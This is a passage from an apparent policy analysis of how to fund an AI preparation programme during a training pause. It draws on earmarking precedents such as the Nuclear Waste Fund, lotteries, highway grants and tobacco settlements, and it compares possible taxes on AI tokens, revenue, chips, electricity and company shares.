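The Land and Water Conservation Fund had the same basic problem as the Nuclear Waste Fund, and Congress eventually fixed it. Congress created the fund in the 1960s to buy land for parks and pay for outdoor recreation, mostly with federal income from offshore oil and gas. The law came to credit the fund with $900 million a year, but Congress still had to appropriate the money, and it appropriated the full amount in only two of those years. By 2020 the fund had an unspent balance of about $22 billion on paper, more than half of everything it had ever received.

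The Great American Outdoors Act of 2020 made the $900 million available every year without further appropriation, though the president and Congress still influence which projects receive it. The change took more than four decades and a coalition that included hunters, conservationists and members of Congress from both parties with parks in their districts. AI preparation has no such coalition, so its supporters would do better to get automatic spending into the original law.

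The 2020 act applied only to new money. Congress must still appropriate the old $22 billion before it can be used, and has little reason to do so because that would count as new spending. Permanent funding has also not ended disputes over how to use the money. In its 2026 budget request, the administration asked to use part of it to maintain existing public property instead of buying land.

The table applies each record to a levy or settlement worth $10 billion over five years.

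| Record | Share used for the purpose | Available from $10 billion ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Waste Fund: spending as a share of fees, 1983–2015 | 35% | 3.5 |
| Tobacco: all state prevention spending as a share of settlement payments, 2026 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Conservation fund before the 2020 act | Less than half | Under 5 |
| Opioid settlements: the required minimum | 85% | 8.5 |

The tobacco figure overstates the settlement's contribution to prevention, because some of the prevention spending comes from taxes. The opioid figure is a requirement, and it is too early to know whether governments will meet it.

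### Testing a proposed AI preparation fund

To let the fund spend without a new vote, the law should make the levy, the interest and any balance available for preparation "without further appropriation", and exempt the money from apportionment. The levy and the spending would then both count as mandatory, so they would roughly cancel out in the budget. Supporters might lose some votes because they could no longer advertise the levy as a way to reduce the deficit, but legislators would lose the main incentive to collect the money and leave it unspent. Legislators could still amend the law, as they did repeatedly with the Prevention and Public Health Fund.

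If Congress refuses to give up its yearly vote on funding, fees like the NRC's are the next best choice. Congress would set the testing agency's budget each year, and developers would pay fees to match. No large balance could build up, and the agency would use little room under the spending limit. This arrangement suits testing and inspection, which continue at a steady rate, but is less suitable for a laboratory that needs several years of guaranteed money before anyone will build it.

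*Who can enforce the fund's purpose, and what can a court order?* The power companies could sue because they had contracts and paid the fees. They got compensation and an end to the fee, as a paying company would want. AI developers paying a levy might want the same. If stalling the programme ended their payments, a developer could benefit from doing so, for instance by refusing to let testers study its models.

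The right to sue should therefore also belong to people who want the work done, such as grant recipients or an independent inspector with their own budget. An attorney general is a weaker choice because the officials who divert the money may belong to the same government. Courts should be able to order the agency to resume the work or give the money to another qualified body. The fund should also have to publish every payment, so that outsiders can check whether a "safety" grant paid for safety research. If the money comes from a settlement, the companies could pay the research body directly, as the tobacco companies paid the foundation.

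*Can anyone sell the future income?* The law should let governments sell or pledge future levy income only to pay for preparation, and should cap the share of each later year's income they can commit. The risk that they sell or pledge it for other purposes is greatest if the money goes to states or a separate public corporation, since the federal government can borrow cheaply through the Treasury. Investors who bought bonds backed by a levy on AI training would also want training to continue, just as holders of tobacco bonds need people to keep buying cigarettes.

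The law governing the Nuclear Waste Fund authorised permanent disposal at only one site, so when the government abandoned that site, it had no other disposal project to spend the money on. Project BioShield's purpose was also too narrow. An AI fund could avoid this problem with a broader purpose, such as detecting dangerous abilities in AI models. If its managers cancelled a project, the money could move to other work on a published list after six months unless Congress objected.

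Returning the unspent money to the developers would be simpler, but it would give them another reason to want the project to fail. Sending it all to one substitute could also cause waste. If a testing project ended with $1.2 billion unspent and the law moved everything to cyber defence, that part of the reference programme would receive six years of funding at once. The law should allow several substitutes and keep the money available for as long as they need it.

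Replacing a canceled project matters even more if restrictions lift only when that project is finished. A 1976 California law barred new reactors until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste, so the failure to build a repository also helped keep the ban in place. When managers cancel an AI project that must be finished before the pause can end, they should have to propose a replacement when they move its money.

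## Whether earmarked revenue raises spending on its purpose

A levy for AI preparation adds little to the programme's budget if the legislature cuts the programme's ordinary funding by nearly as much as the levy raises, even if managers spend every dollar of the levy on preparation. How much a levy adds therefore depends on how often legislatures make such cuts and whether the law can stop them.

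### When a label on money has no effect

Suppose a state spends $10 billion a year from general funds on schools, and a new lottery brings in $1 billion that the law reserves for them. Suppose also that legislators would give schools 20 cents of any extra dollar, whatever its source. They now want to spend $10.2 billion on schools, so they use the $1 billion from the lottery and cut general funds to $9.2 billion. Schools gain $200 million, the same amount they would have gained from a lottery with no earmark, even though all the lottery money goes to them.

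The result changes if the earmark is larger than the government would have spent anyway. A government that wants to spend $200 million on a purpose and receives $1 billion earmarked for it can withdraw only its own $200 million, so spending has to rise to $1 billion. A law can also forbid the government from withdrawing its own money. Money also often stays where it first arrives, which economists call the flypaper effect. *The Flypaper Effect Unstuck* (Knight, 2000) describes earlier research which found that federal grants raise state spending far more than an equal rise in residents' income does, often dollar for dollar.

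Political incentives could either raise or lower other spending on the earmarked purpose. Pantuosco, Seyfried and Stonebraker, in *The Impact of Lotteries on State Education Expenditures*, suggest that an earmark can make school spending more rewarding for legislators, who then appropriate additional money. But a well-advertised education lottery can convince poorly informed voters that schools have enough money, which makes it politically safer to divert general funds. An "AI safety levy" could easily reassure voters in the same way.

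### The reference programme with a $1 billion levy

Suppose the reference programme is to receive $1 billion a year of general money and $1 billion from a levy. If legislators withdraw 60 cents of general money for every levy dollar, general money falls to $400 million and the programme receives $1.4 billion. Raising the levy further would add only 40 cents per dollar until the levy reached about $1.67 billion, when no general money would be left. The levy would therefore have to raise $2 billion to bring the total to $2 billion.

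Legislators can withdraw only the original $1 billion of general funding, but that calculation sets no limit on withdrawals. If they withdraw 60 cents for each dollar the levy raises, the original $1 billion is gone once the levy raises about $1.67 billion. Every further levy dollar adds a full dollar to the programme, which reaches $2 billion when the levy raises $2 billion. The $2.5 billion answer would require general funding of minus $500 million.

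| General money withdrawn per levy dollar | Programme receives with a $1 billion levy ($ billion) | Levy needed to reach $2 billion ($ billion) | General money left at that point ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 26 cents | 1.74 | 1.35 | 0.65 |
| 40 cents | 1.60 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 60 cents | 1.40 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 100 cents | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

If legislators withdraw 50 cents or more, the levy has to raise the full $2 billion. A drafter who expects heavy withdrawal could therefore set the levy to cover the whole programme, which removes the uncertainty about general money but leaves the programme with only one source of income. If levy revenue fell by a quarter, the programme would lose $500 million, and legislators would not have to restore the general money they had withdrawn.

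### Why governments earmark anyway

James Buchanan gave the classic economic case for earmarking in *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963). He argued that general taxation resembles a shop that sells two goods only as a bundle, because a voter who wants more of one public service and less of another has to accept or reject the whole budget. If each service has its own tax, voters can see what each one costs and decide separately how much of it to buy.

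Buchanan's argument holds only if the earmarked tax pays for the whole service. In the example above, a voter who supports raising the levy by $100 million gets only $40 million more preparation, and the other $60 million goes to purposes voters weren't asked about. The link between the tax and the service returns only when the service no longer receives general revenue.

*Political uncertainty and the earmarking of environmental taxes* (Brett and Keen, 2000) offers an explanation of earmarking that fits an AI pause better. In the United States, a range of environmental taxes feed trust funds, although the standard economic advice is to use the revenue to cut taxes that do more harm. The paper attributes this to politicians' uncertainty about who will hold office next. A politician who cares about the environment may lose to one who doesn't, and the successor could spend unrestricted revenue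 on anything. Earmarking limits the successor's choices, but it sometimes sends money to a programme that no longer deserves it.

Marsiliani and Renstrom (2000), in *Time Inconsistency in Environmental Policy*, examine the related problem of a government that has reason to abandon its earlier promises about taxes and public spending. In their two-period model, earmarking only partly makes up for the government's inability to bind itself. Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, also lists more credible promises as a possible benefit of earmarking.

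All of this assumes that the earmark restricts something a later legislature cares about. A legislature that dislikes the reference programme can leave the levy alone and cut the $1 billion of general money, so the law has to protect both the levy and the general money.

### Lottery money for schools

State lotteries are the closest large body of evidence, because the legislature that receives the earmarked money usually controls general school funding too. *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (Evans and Zhang, 2007) compares lottery states over time. At the time of the study, 16 of the 38 states with lotteries earmarked the profits for primary and secondary schools. Evans and Zhang estimate that each earmarked dollar raises school spending by 50 to 70 cents, and they reject the hypothesis that it raises spending by the full dollar.

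Novarro's *Does Earmarking Matter?* (2002) finds that a lottery dollar earmarked for education raises school spending by about 36 cents more than one with no earmark, and by 60 cents more than one earmarked for something else. These differences understate the total schools receive from a dollar earmarked for education. For example, if schools would have received 25 cents of a dollar with no earmark, they would receive about 61 cents of an earmarked one, which fits Evans and Zhang's range.

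An older and broader study, *The Effect of Earmarked Revenues On the Level and Composition of Expenditures* (Dye and McGuire, 1992), found much weaker effects on total state spending, schools, highways and aid to local governments. An extra earmarked dollar raised spending by much less than a dollar or not at all, and states that relied more on earmarks spent the same or less. However, states may rely on earmarks because their voters resist general taxes, which would make earmarking look less effective than it is.

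An earmark can also change how a government divides money within a field. In *Supplement or Supplant?*, Bell, Wehde and Stucky (2020) compared states that earmarked lottery money for higher education with states that did not, from 1990 to 2009. General appropriations rose by about 5 per cent and scholarships for high-achieving students by 135 per cent, but aid for poor students fell by about 12 per cent. An AI programme's total funding could similarly grow while the regulators' share shrank, so the law should track each budget line separately.

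### Federal money for highways

Economists have disagreed most about highway grants. The grants' effect is hard to measure because states whose voters like roads may elect members of Congress who are good at winning road money. Those states would spend heavily on roads even without the grants, so a simple comparison overstates how much federal money adds to road spending.

To get around this, Knight (2002), in *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending*, used measures of the political power of a state's delegation, such as its seats on the transportation committees and its average tenure. These affect how much federal money a state receives but should not affect how much its voters want roads. He found that each extra federal dollar raised highway spending by only about 12 cents between 1983 and 1997.

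That estimate has not held up well. Leduc and Wilson (2022), in *The Road of Federal Infrastructure Spending Passes Through the States*, reproduced it using Knight's data, with a standard error of about 42 cents, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from well below zero to about 94 cents. When they controlled for events that affect all states in a given year, such as recessions, the estimate rose to about 54 cents. Adding data up to 2018 raised it to roughly $1.60.

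Political power was a weak predictor of grants, which makes all of these estimates unreliable. Leduc and Wilson therefore used the amounts that federal formulas assign to each state, mostly from road data about three years old. They found that for each extra federal dollar, state highway spending rises by about $1.17 in the same year and about $1.30 over six years. States usually have to pay 20 per cent of the cost of a federally funded road, so a federal dollar normally supports a project worth $1.25. This matching requirement could explain much of the result.

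Estimates from government auditors and budget analysts fall in between. GAO's *Federal-Aid Highways* (2004) estimates that states used about half of the increase in federal highway grants since 1982 to replace state and local money. The Congressional Budget Office's *Fiscal Substitution in Spending for Highway Infrastructure* (2021) estimates that state and local governments cut their own spending on highway capital projects by 26 cents for each dollar of formula grants. The likely range is 14 to 38 cents, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *CBO Finds One-Fourth of Federal Highway Funding Increases Offset by State/Local Cuts*.

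| Study | Money | Extra spending per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Dye and McGuire | Earmarked state revenue | Nothing, or much less than $1 |
| Evans and Zhang | Lottery profits for schools | $0.50–0.70 |
| Knight | Federal highway grants, 1983–97 | $0.12 |
| GAO | Federal highway grants since 1982 | About $0.50 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Federal highway formula grants | $0.74 |
| Leduc and Wilson | Federal highway grants, including data to 2018 | $1.17 |

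Most of these estimates describe the first year or so, and governments may need longer to adjust. *Are State Governments Roadblocks to Federal Stimulus?* (Leduc and Wilson, 2013) reviews the flypaper research, including a study by Gordon of federal grants to school districts with many poor children. New census counts changed these grants unexpectedly, which let her trace their effect on school spending. Spending at first rose by about a dollar for each extra grant dollar, but after several years almost none of the increase remained. A five-year preparation programme could similarly appear to keep its general funding in the first year and lose much of it by the fourth.

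### Tobacco settlements and health taxes

Singhal found in *Special interest groups and the allocation of public funds* (2008) that the median state spent nothing on tobacco control before the tobacco settlement and $2.30 per person after it. This is hard to explain with standard theory, because states could already have funded tobacco control from any other revenue and had chosen not to.

Singhal's explanation is that politicians deal repeatedly with interest groups that can bring money into the government. If a group helps to win a windfall and gets nothing from it, it has less reason to help next time. Leduc and Wilson found something similar after the 2009 Recovery Act, which sent states emergency money during the recession. States where the public-works industry supplied a larger share of political donations spent more of their highway grants on highways. So money may be spent on its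 intended purpose largely because an organised group expects to receive it.

Recent work on health taxes gives less reason for optimism. Khanal, Mintz and MacKinnon (2024), in *Does Earmarking Lead to More per Capita Public Health Spending?*, find that earmarked taxes do not raise public health spending per person in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Spending may even be more than $800 per person lower in countries with these taxes. The earmark alone is unlikely to cause a gap that large, because countries that fund health care through dedicated taxes differ from the others in many ways.

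Bloom (2023) reports from World Bank case studies that earmarks did not always protect health funding from other political priorities. Jamaica's National Health Fund, for example, received 20 per cent of a consumption tax on tobacco and 5 per cent of the same tax on alcohol and petroleum. Earmarking part of an existing tax brings in no new money, so it leaves less for the rest of the budget and gives the finance ministry an immediate reason to recover the loss from the health budget.

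The health organisation Resolve to Save Lives (2026) also warns that treasuries often reduce a health budget when earmarked money arrives. But it rightly notes that the tax might not exist without the earmark. The Philippines and Ghana both used a popular health purpose to overcome opposition to higher taxes. If the alternative is no levy, 40 cents of extra preparation per dollar is better than nothing.

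The same discount applies to forecasts of what such taxes could pay for. *Managing the Politics of Earmarked Health Taxes* (Smith and Hellowell, 2023) cites an estimate that higher taxes on unhealthy products could raise $24.7 billion in 54 low- and middle-income countries by 2030. Giving half to health would shrink the health funding gap in the two poorer income groups by $9.5 billion. If finance ministries there withdrew 60 cents of other health funding for each earmarked dollar, the gap would shrink by only $3.8 billion.

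### Rules against withdrawing general money

A maintenance-of-effort rule requires a government to keep its own spending at a stated level as a condition of receiving earmarked money. Under the Recovery Act's rule for transport, governors had to certify that until September 30, 2010, their states would spend the amount they had planned before the grants. A state that fell short risked losing some future federal aid.

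The rule was hard to apply because many states had no way to identify their planned spending, and some programmes belonged to local governments that governors did not control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Transportation Infrastructure Investment as Economic Stimulus* (2020), the transport department issued guidance on the rule seven times in the first year.

Researchers disagree about whether states added their own money to these highway grants or withdrew it. Leduc and Wilson estimate that each grant dollar raised state highway spending by a total of $2 to $3 by 2012. To separate the effect of the grants from local conditions, they used a 1944 map of proposed interstate roads, which still predicts which states get more highway money. The Congressional Budget Office also finds that states and localities added their own money, and thinks the maintenance-of-effort rule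 may have helped. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the economist Bill Dupor calculated that states withdrew 81 cents of their own money per grant dollar despite the rule.

Even from the favourable estimates, we can't tell whether the rule worked, because every state faced it and there was no comparison group. Leduc and Wilson consider such rules difficult to enforce, especially in a recession. Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue* notes that federal money for poor schools has safeguards against substitution that lottery money for colleges mostly lacks. Yet the effect on spending still faded in the poor-schools programme that Gordon studied. The rules probably slow the withdrawal of other funding more than they prevent it.

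A government has several ways to comply on paper while cutting the real work:

- **Choosing a convenient base year.** If legislators cut general funding from $1 billion to $700 million while they debate the levy, and the law uses the later year as its baseline, they keep the $300 million. An average of the years before anyone proposed the levy is harder to manipulate. The baseline should also rise with costs.
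- **Relabelling other spending.** A government could count $300 million of ordinary computer security as AI preparation and cut safety research by the same amount. Listing the protected accounts by name in the law, and having an outside auditor calculate the total, would make this more difficult.
- **Granting waivers.** Governments want exemptions in a recession, which is when general funding is most likely to fall. A waiver should expire after a year and require the government to publish its reasons and a date for restoring the money.

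The penalty is a bigger problem for a national AI levy, because the federal government can punish a state by withholding a grant, but no higher government can punish Congress. If the law blocked levy spending whenever general money fell, the preparation programme would lose money from both sources. With general money down to $400 million, a rule releasing one levy dollar for each general dollar would leave the programme with $800 million instead of $1.4 billion. Legislators might not mind, since the blocked $600 million would still reduce the deficit, as the unspent nuclear waste fees did. Stopping collection of the levy would cost the government revenue, but it would also give developers a reason to lobby for cuts in the general budget.

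A better option is to put the general money into the same permanent appropriation as the levy, so that Congress has to pass a new law to withdraw it.

### How much of this applies to AI safety

In theory, an AI levy should raise spending on its purpose at first. Even if Congress responded to a $1 billion levy by withdrawing all of the roughly $55 million it gives NIST for AI work, spending would still rise by about $945 million. School budgets are far larger than lottery profits, so legislators always have general money to withdraw. Tobacco control is a closer comparison for an AI levy than schools or highways, because most states started with no spending on it.

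This protection covers what legislators spent last year, but not any increase they would otherwise have approved. In the example, the $1 billion of general money is only planned, so if the levy passes first, Congress may never approve it, and no cut will appear in any budget. A maintenance-of-effort rule with 2026 as its base year would require Congress to keep CAISI at $10 million, but would not stop it from dropping the proposed increase to $28 million. For AI, the law should state the future general contribution in dollars instead of relying on past spending.

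Biological and cyber defence are more like schools, because governments already pay for them. The main federal grant for state and local health preparedness is $735 million a year, more than three times the $215 million the programme budgets for biological defence. Legislators could cover that entire amount by cutting the older grant, and the public would gain little protection. The highway record also suggests tracking spending on each part of the programme. Streetsblog USA's *Biden Infrastructure Bill Spurred Increase in State and Local Highway Spending* (2025) reports that after the 2021 infrastructure law, state and local highway spending rose while investment in public transit stayed flat, even though the law included a historic investment in transit.

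Companies can also cut their own safety spending. Much of the work on AI safety takes place inside the developers, and a company that pays a large levy may decide that it has already done its share. A legal minimum for a developer's safety spending would be easier to enforce than one for Congress, because a developer answers to a higher authority, but the relabelling problem would be at least as bad.

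AI preparation also lacks a lobby like the road-building industry, at least at first. The laboratories, universities and testing companies that receive the early grants might become one, and would then defend useless projects along with good ones. Until then, the levy would probably add nearly its full value to preparation spending in the first year or two, and perhaps 50 to 70 cents on the dollar once the programme has a large general budget that legislators can divert to other uses. The lottery studies support that range better than the highway studies do, because a levy, like a lottery, gives new money to the same legislators who control existing funds.

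## Choosing what to tax when frontier training has stopped

A tax on frontier training would stop raising money during a pause, though it seems a natural way to pay for preparation because the most capable models pose the greatest danger. Suppose developers spend $10 billion a year on large training runs, and a 20 per cent tax on that spending funds the reference programme. When training stops, the programme loses its $2 billion a year just as its work begins. Its managers could get their budget back only by letting training resume, which would give them a strong reason to call the preparation finished.

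A training tax could still help if Congress collected it for a year or two before the pause and saved the money. A drafter who wants steady income has to tax something that continues during the pause.

Which activities continue, and so can still be taxed, depends on the wording of the pause. *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, an article in The Standard, describes a bill introduced in September 2026 that would stop companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning systems above 10²⁵ operations, and from deploying unreleased ones. Companies could presumably keep selling the models they have already released, so customers would keep paying and data centres would keep using electricity. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many other options, from water fees for data centres to public ownership of AI companies.

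### The rates that would raise $2 billion

Anthropic's amended share prospectus reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*), equivalent to about $68 billion a year. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*). A tax of 1.7 per cent on the combined $118 billion would pay for the reference programme and add 34 cents to a $20 subscription.

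The OpenAI figure comes from unnamed sources and could be wrong. Writing in *Scoop* in September, Mills (2026) put the company's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. If $50 billion is correct, a tax rate based on Mills's figure would leave the programme about $290 million a year short. The two companies have also calculated revenue differently in the past, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. A tax law would need its own definition of revenue and audited accounts.

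Chip sales are a larger tax base. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending October 25, a rate of about $430 billion a year.

| Base | Size per year | Rate that raises $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue | $118 billion | 1.7% |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales | $430 billion | 0.46% |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales, if they halve | $215 billion | 0.93% |
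| Nvidia's net profit | $261 billion | 0.77% |
| Electricity used by US data centres | 176 billion kWh | 1.14 cents per kWh |
| OpenAI and Anthropic shares | $2,650 billion (total value) | 0.08% each year, or 0.38% once for all five years |

The company figures are worldwide, so a US tax that covered only American sales would need higher rates. The profit figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A tax on AI developers' profits would be much less reliable, because Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in a quarter of record revenue.

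A pause would probably affect AI developers' revenue less than it would affect chip sales. OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly flat for the two months to the end of November, largely because customers were unimpressed by its latest model. This suggests that a developer without a better model to sell stops growing but keeps most of its income. The evidence is weak because it covers only two months, and a pause could last for years.

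Developers buy many of their chips for training, so a pause could easily halve sales. A 0.46 per cent tax would then raise only $1 billion. Sales might take a year or more to fall, because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and OpenAI to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Sales might hardly fall at all if the government made companies use their chips to run existing models, as the AI Futures Project suggests.

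### Taxing revenue or tokens

AI companies charge many customers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on token sales, such as 10 cents on every dollar. The money would go to the country where the customer lives, so countries without AI developers would also benefit.

Tokens are hard to count from outside a company. The same text can be divided into tokens in several valid ways, and many models produce hidden reasoning tokens that users never see. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers audit the counts without looking inside the model. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate for that kind of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two methods have unsolved problems, so for now only the most intrusive one would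 work.

Much of this auditing is unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the customer's bill, as in the paper's own example, because tax officials can check invoices. The number of tokens matters only if the tax is a fixed amount per token. The same distinction weakens one of the paper's arguments against taxing computing operations. If a developer finds a way to produce 1,000 tokens with half as many operations, it pays half as much tax on operations. Irwin and colleagues say that the token tax would stay the same. But a percentage tax falls when the developer cuts its prices, as OpenAI did aggressively in 2026, so it would also fall if the developer passed the saving on to customers.

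A fixed tax per token also has a problem, because developers decide what a token is. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin makes this objection in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax either tokens or AI revenue, whichever produces more tax. In an interview quoted on TaxProf Blog, Casar says this would stop companies from gaming the tax by redefining tokens. A preparation levy could instead tax revenue alone.

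Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales to businesses, because taxing what companies buy distorts how they produce things. This exemption would be expensive for a preparation fund, because Anthropic has built much of its business around corporate customers, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. If businesses accounted for three-quarters of the two companies' revenue, exempting them would raise the necessary tax rate from 1.7 to 6.8 per cent. A low tax that includes business sales is probably better.

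Companies could avoid a revenue tax by selling AI as part of another product. A firm that includes a chatbot in its office software would have to report how much of the subscription price was for AI, and would have an incentive to understate it. Customers could also avoid the tax by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computers. Casar's bill would tax companies that use these models to reduce workforce costs, but it would be hard to prove that a company had used them for that purpose. A preparation levy does not need that test and could tax the computers instead.

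### Taxing chips and data centres

A chip tax is easy to collect because few companies sell advanced AI chips. The largest cloud companies bought 56 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre products in the latest quarter, so officials could check Nvidia's records against theirs. The law would also have to cover chips that companies such as Google design for themselves. Otherwise the tax would favour companies big enough to design their own chips.

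A tax on new chips would not cover the millions already in use. An annual charge on installed chips would bring in steadier income during a pause, when companies might buy few new chips but keep running their old ones. The government would need a register of who owned which chips, but it might need one anyway to enforce the pause.

Electricity is even easier to measure. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with a capacity above 1 megawatt. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). At the 1.14 cents needed to raise $2 billion, a one-gigawatt data centre running all year would pay about $100 million. Operators could avoid the tax by moving abroad, or by generating their own power if the law counted only electricity bought from a utility. The tax would also fall on data centres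 unrelated to AI, such as those that store medical records or stream films.

Another option is to end the tax break that lets companies deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment in the year they buy it. Ending it for AI data centres would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). That averages about $3 billion a year, but the revenue depends on new investment, so it would shrink if companies stopped building. Some of the early revenue would also be lost later, when companies claimed the postponed deductions.

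### Taking shares or charging fees

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would tax ownership by requiring companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI to make a one-time payment of 50 per cent of their shares. Leddy writes in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that companies would also have to separate their AI business from their other operations within 90 days. The shares could go into a public investment fund that makes annual payments to Americans.

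The reference programme would need much less. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public in November. At those prices, shares worth 0.38 per cent of the two companies' combined value would pay for all five years. Holding the shares for long would be risky, because Anthropic's share price fell below its listing price and then rose 45 per cent above it. Selling early would avoid that risk.

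A large public stake would give the government a financial interest in ending the pause. If the two companies' value rose by 10 per cent because investors thought training was about to resume, a half share would gain about $130 billion, thirteen times the cost of the whole programme. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects more broadly that a government cannot regulate companies neutrally while it owns part of them. A small stake sold immediately would largely avoid both problems, but some investors would still worry that Congress might take more later.

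A regulator can base its fees on its costs, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a state law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 and sets up an AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers will share the department's cost of administering their disclosure statements, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A pause would not necessarily reduce this income.

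Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a federal version but has not yet introduced it as a bill. Under her plan, AI companies would need a public charter, and their fees would fund a national authority that would also manage federal testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

Similar fees could pay for the reference programme's regulators and secure testing facilities, which cost $260 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Developers could fairly object to paying for vaccines and basic research through a regulatory fee. Fees can also affect a regulator's judgement.

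The last column of this table shows what would increase the fund's income if the rate stayed the same.

| Base | Ease of measurement | Main ways to avoid it | Economic cost | What would bring in more money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, at a fixed amount each | Hard | Redefine tokens; run open-weight models privately | Makes AI more expensive, especially cheap models | More use of AI, with or without a pause |
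| AI revenue | Fairly easy, except for companies that sell many products | Hide AI in the price of something else | Makes AI more expensive; may tax it again at each resale | New models, so usually the end of the pause |
| Chip sales | Easy | Buy or rent chips abroad | Discourages investment | The end of the pause, if training needs more chips |
| Data-centre electricity | Very easy | Generate power on site; move abroad | Taxes other computing as well | More computing of any kind |
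| Company shares | Easy for listed companies | Restructure or move before the tax applies | Discourages investors | Higher share prices, probably from the end of the pause |
| Regulatory fees | Easy | Stay below the size threshold | Small | A larger regulator |

### Who would get the money

Most of the current proposals would spend little or nothing on safety. The most detailed is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Rep. Greg Casar introduced on August 6. While unemployment is 5 per cent or less, companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is more, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). At 3 per cent, OpenAI and Anthropic would pay about $3.5 billion a year, more than enough for the reference programme. But the money would fund jobs in areas such as house building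 and child care, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Scientific research is one of the permitted areas, so a little of the money might reach AI safety.

Casar also introduced the House version of the September pause bill. Congress could combine the two bills by giving part of the tax to preparation, but two of the tax bill's provisions would need to change. According to PolicyRisk, the tax would start a year after the bill became law, and the Treasury could suspend it in an extraordinary national emergency. A pause might begin in such an emergency, and suspending the tax would then cut off funding for preparation when it was most urgent.

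In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, governments could support people's incomes by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. He has separately suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from the use of AI models. The essay also calls for mandatory safety testing, but it does not connect the taxes to the cost of that testing.

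The economist Charles Jones has raised the possibility of a tax to fund safety research. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) lists a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI, among his ideas for reducing the danger. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from what people would pay to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death, which is $100,000 per person if a life is worth $10 million. Most versions of his model justify spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even with no weight given to future generations.

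For the United States, 1 per cent of GDP is around $300 billion, or 150 times the reference programme. Raising that much from chips would require a tax of about 70 per cent on Nvidia's data-centre sales, and a rate that high would destroy much of the tax base. A chip tax could pay for the reference programme, but not for one as large as Jones's model implies is warranted.

| Proposal | What companies would pay on | Who would benefit |
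|---|---|---|
| Casar's tax bill | Tokens or AI revenue | Workers, through public jobs |
| Sanders's bill | Company shares | The public, through direct payments |
| Amodei's ideas | AI revenue or capital gains | People who lose income |
| Irwin and colleagues | Tokens | Governments that lose tax revenue |
| Salinas's bill | Data-centre electricity | Housing, public lands, waste clean-up and infrastructure |
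| Jones's suggestion | GPUs | Safety research |
| New York's RAISE Act | The regulator's costs | The state regulator |
| Jayapal's framework | Charters | The federal regulator and its testing |

According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate's tax committee, has drafted a tax on data centres' gross receipts. When he first presented the idea, he said a priority should be helping people harmed by AI's economic effects. The law firm Akin thinks Congress is more likely to remove tax breaks than to pass the new tax. Supporters of AI preparation would have to compete for the money with workers' groups, which have more members and an older claim on legislators' attention.

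### The economists' case against a compute tax

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026) argues that computing power is an input to other products, including medicines, weather forecasts and fraud detection. Taxing an input makes companies produce less efficiently, so it is better to tax what people finally consume. A tax on chips or data centres is also a tax on investment. If companies respond by investing less or moving abroad, workers may pay for the tax through lower wages.

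He sees practical problems too. A legislature would have to decide whether a chip that renders a video game counts as AI, and every exemption would attract lobbyists. He also doubts that the tax would raise enough for large payments to the public.

Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* makes a similar case and adds that redesigning the tax system around mass unemployment would be premature, because nobody knows how AI will change the demand for workers. Both sources cite the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who compare taxing compute to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

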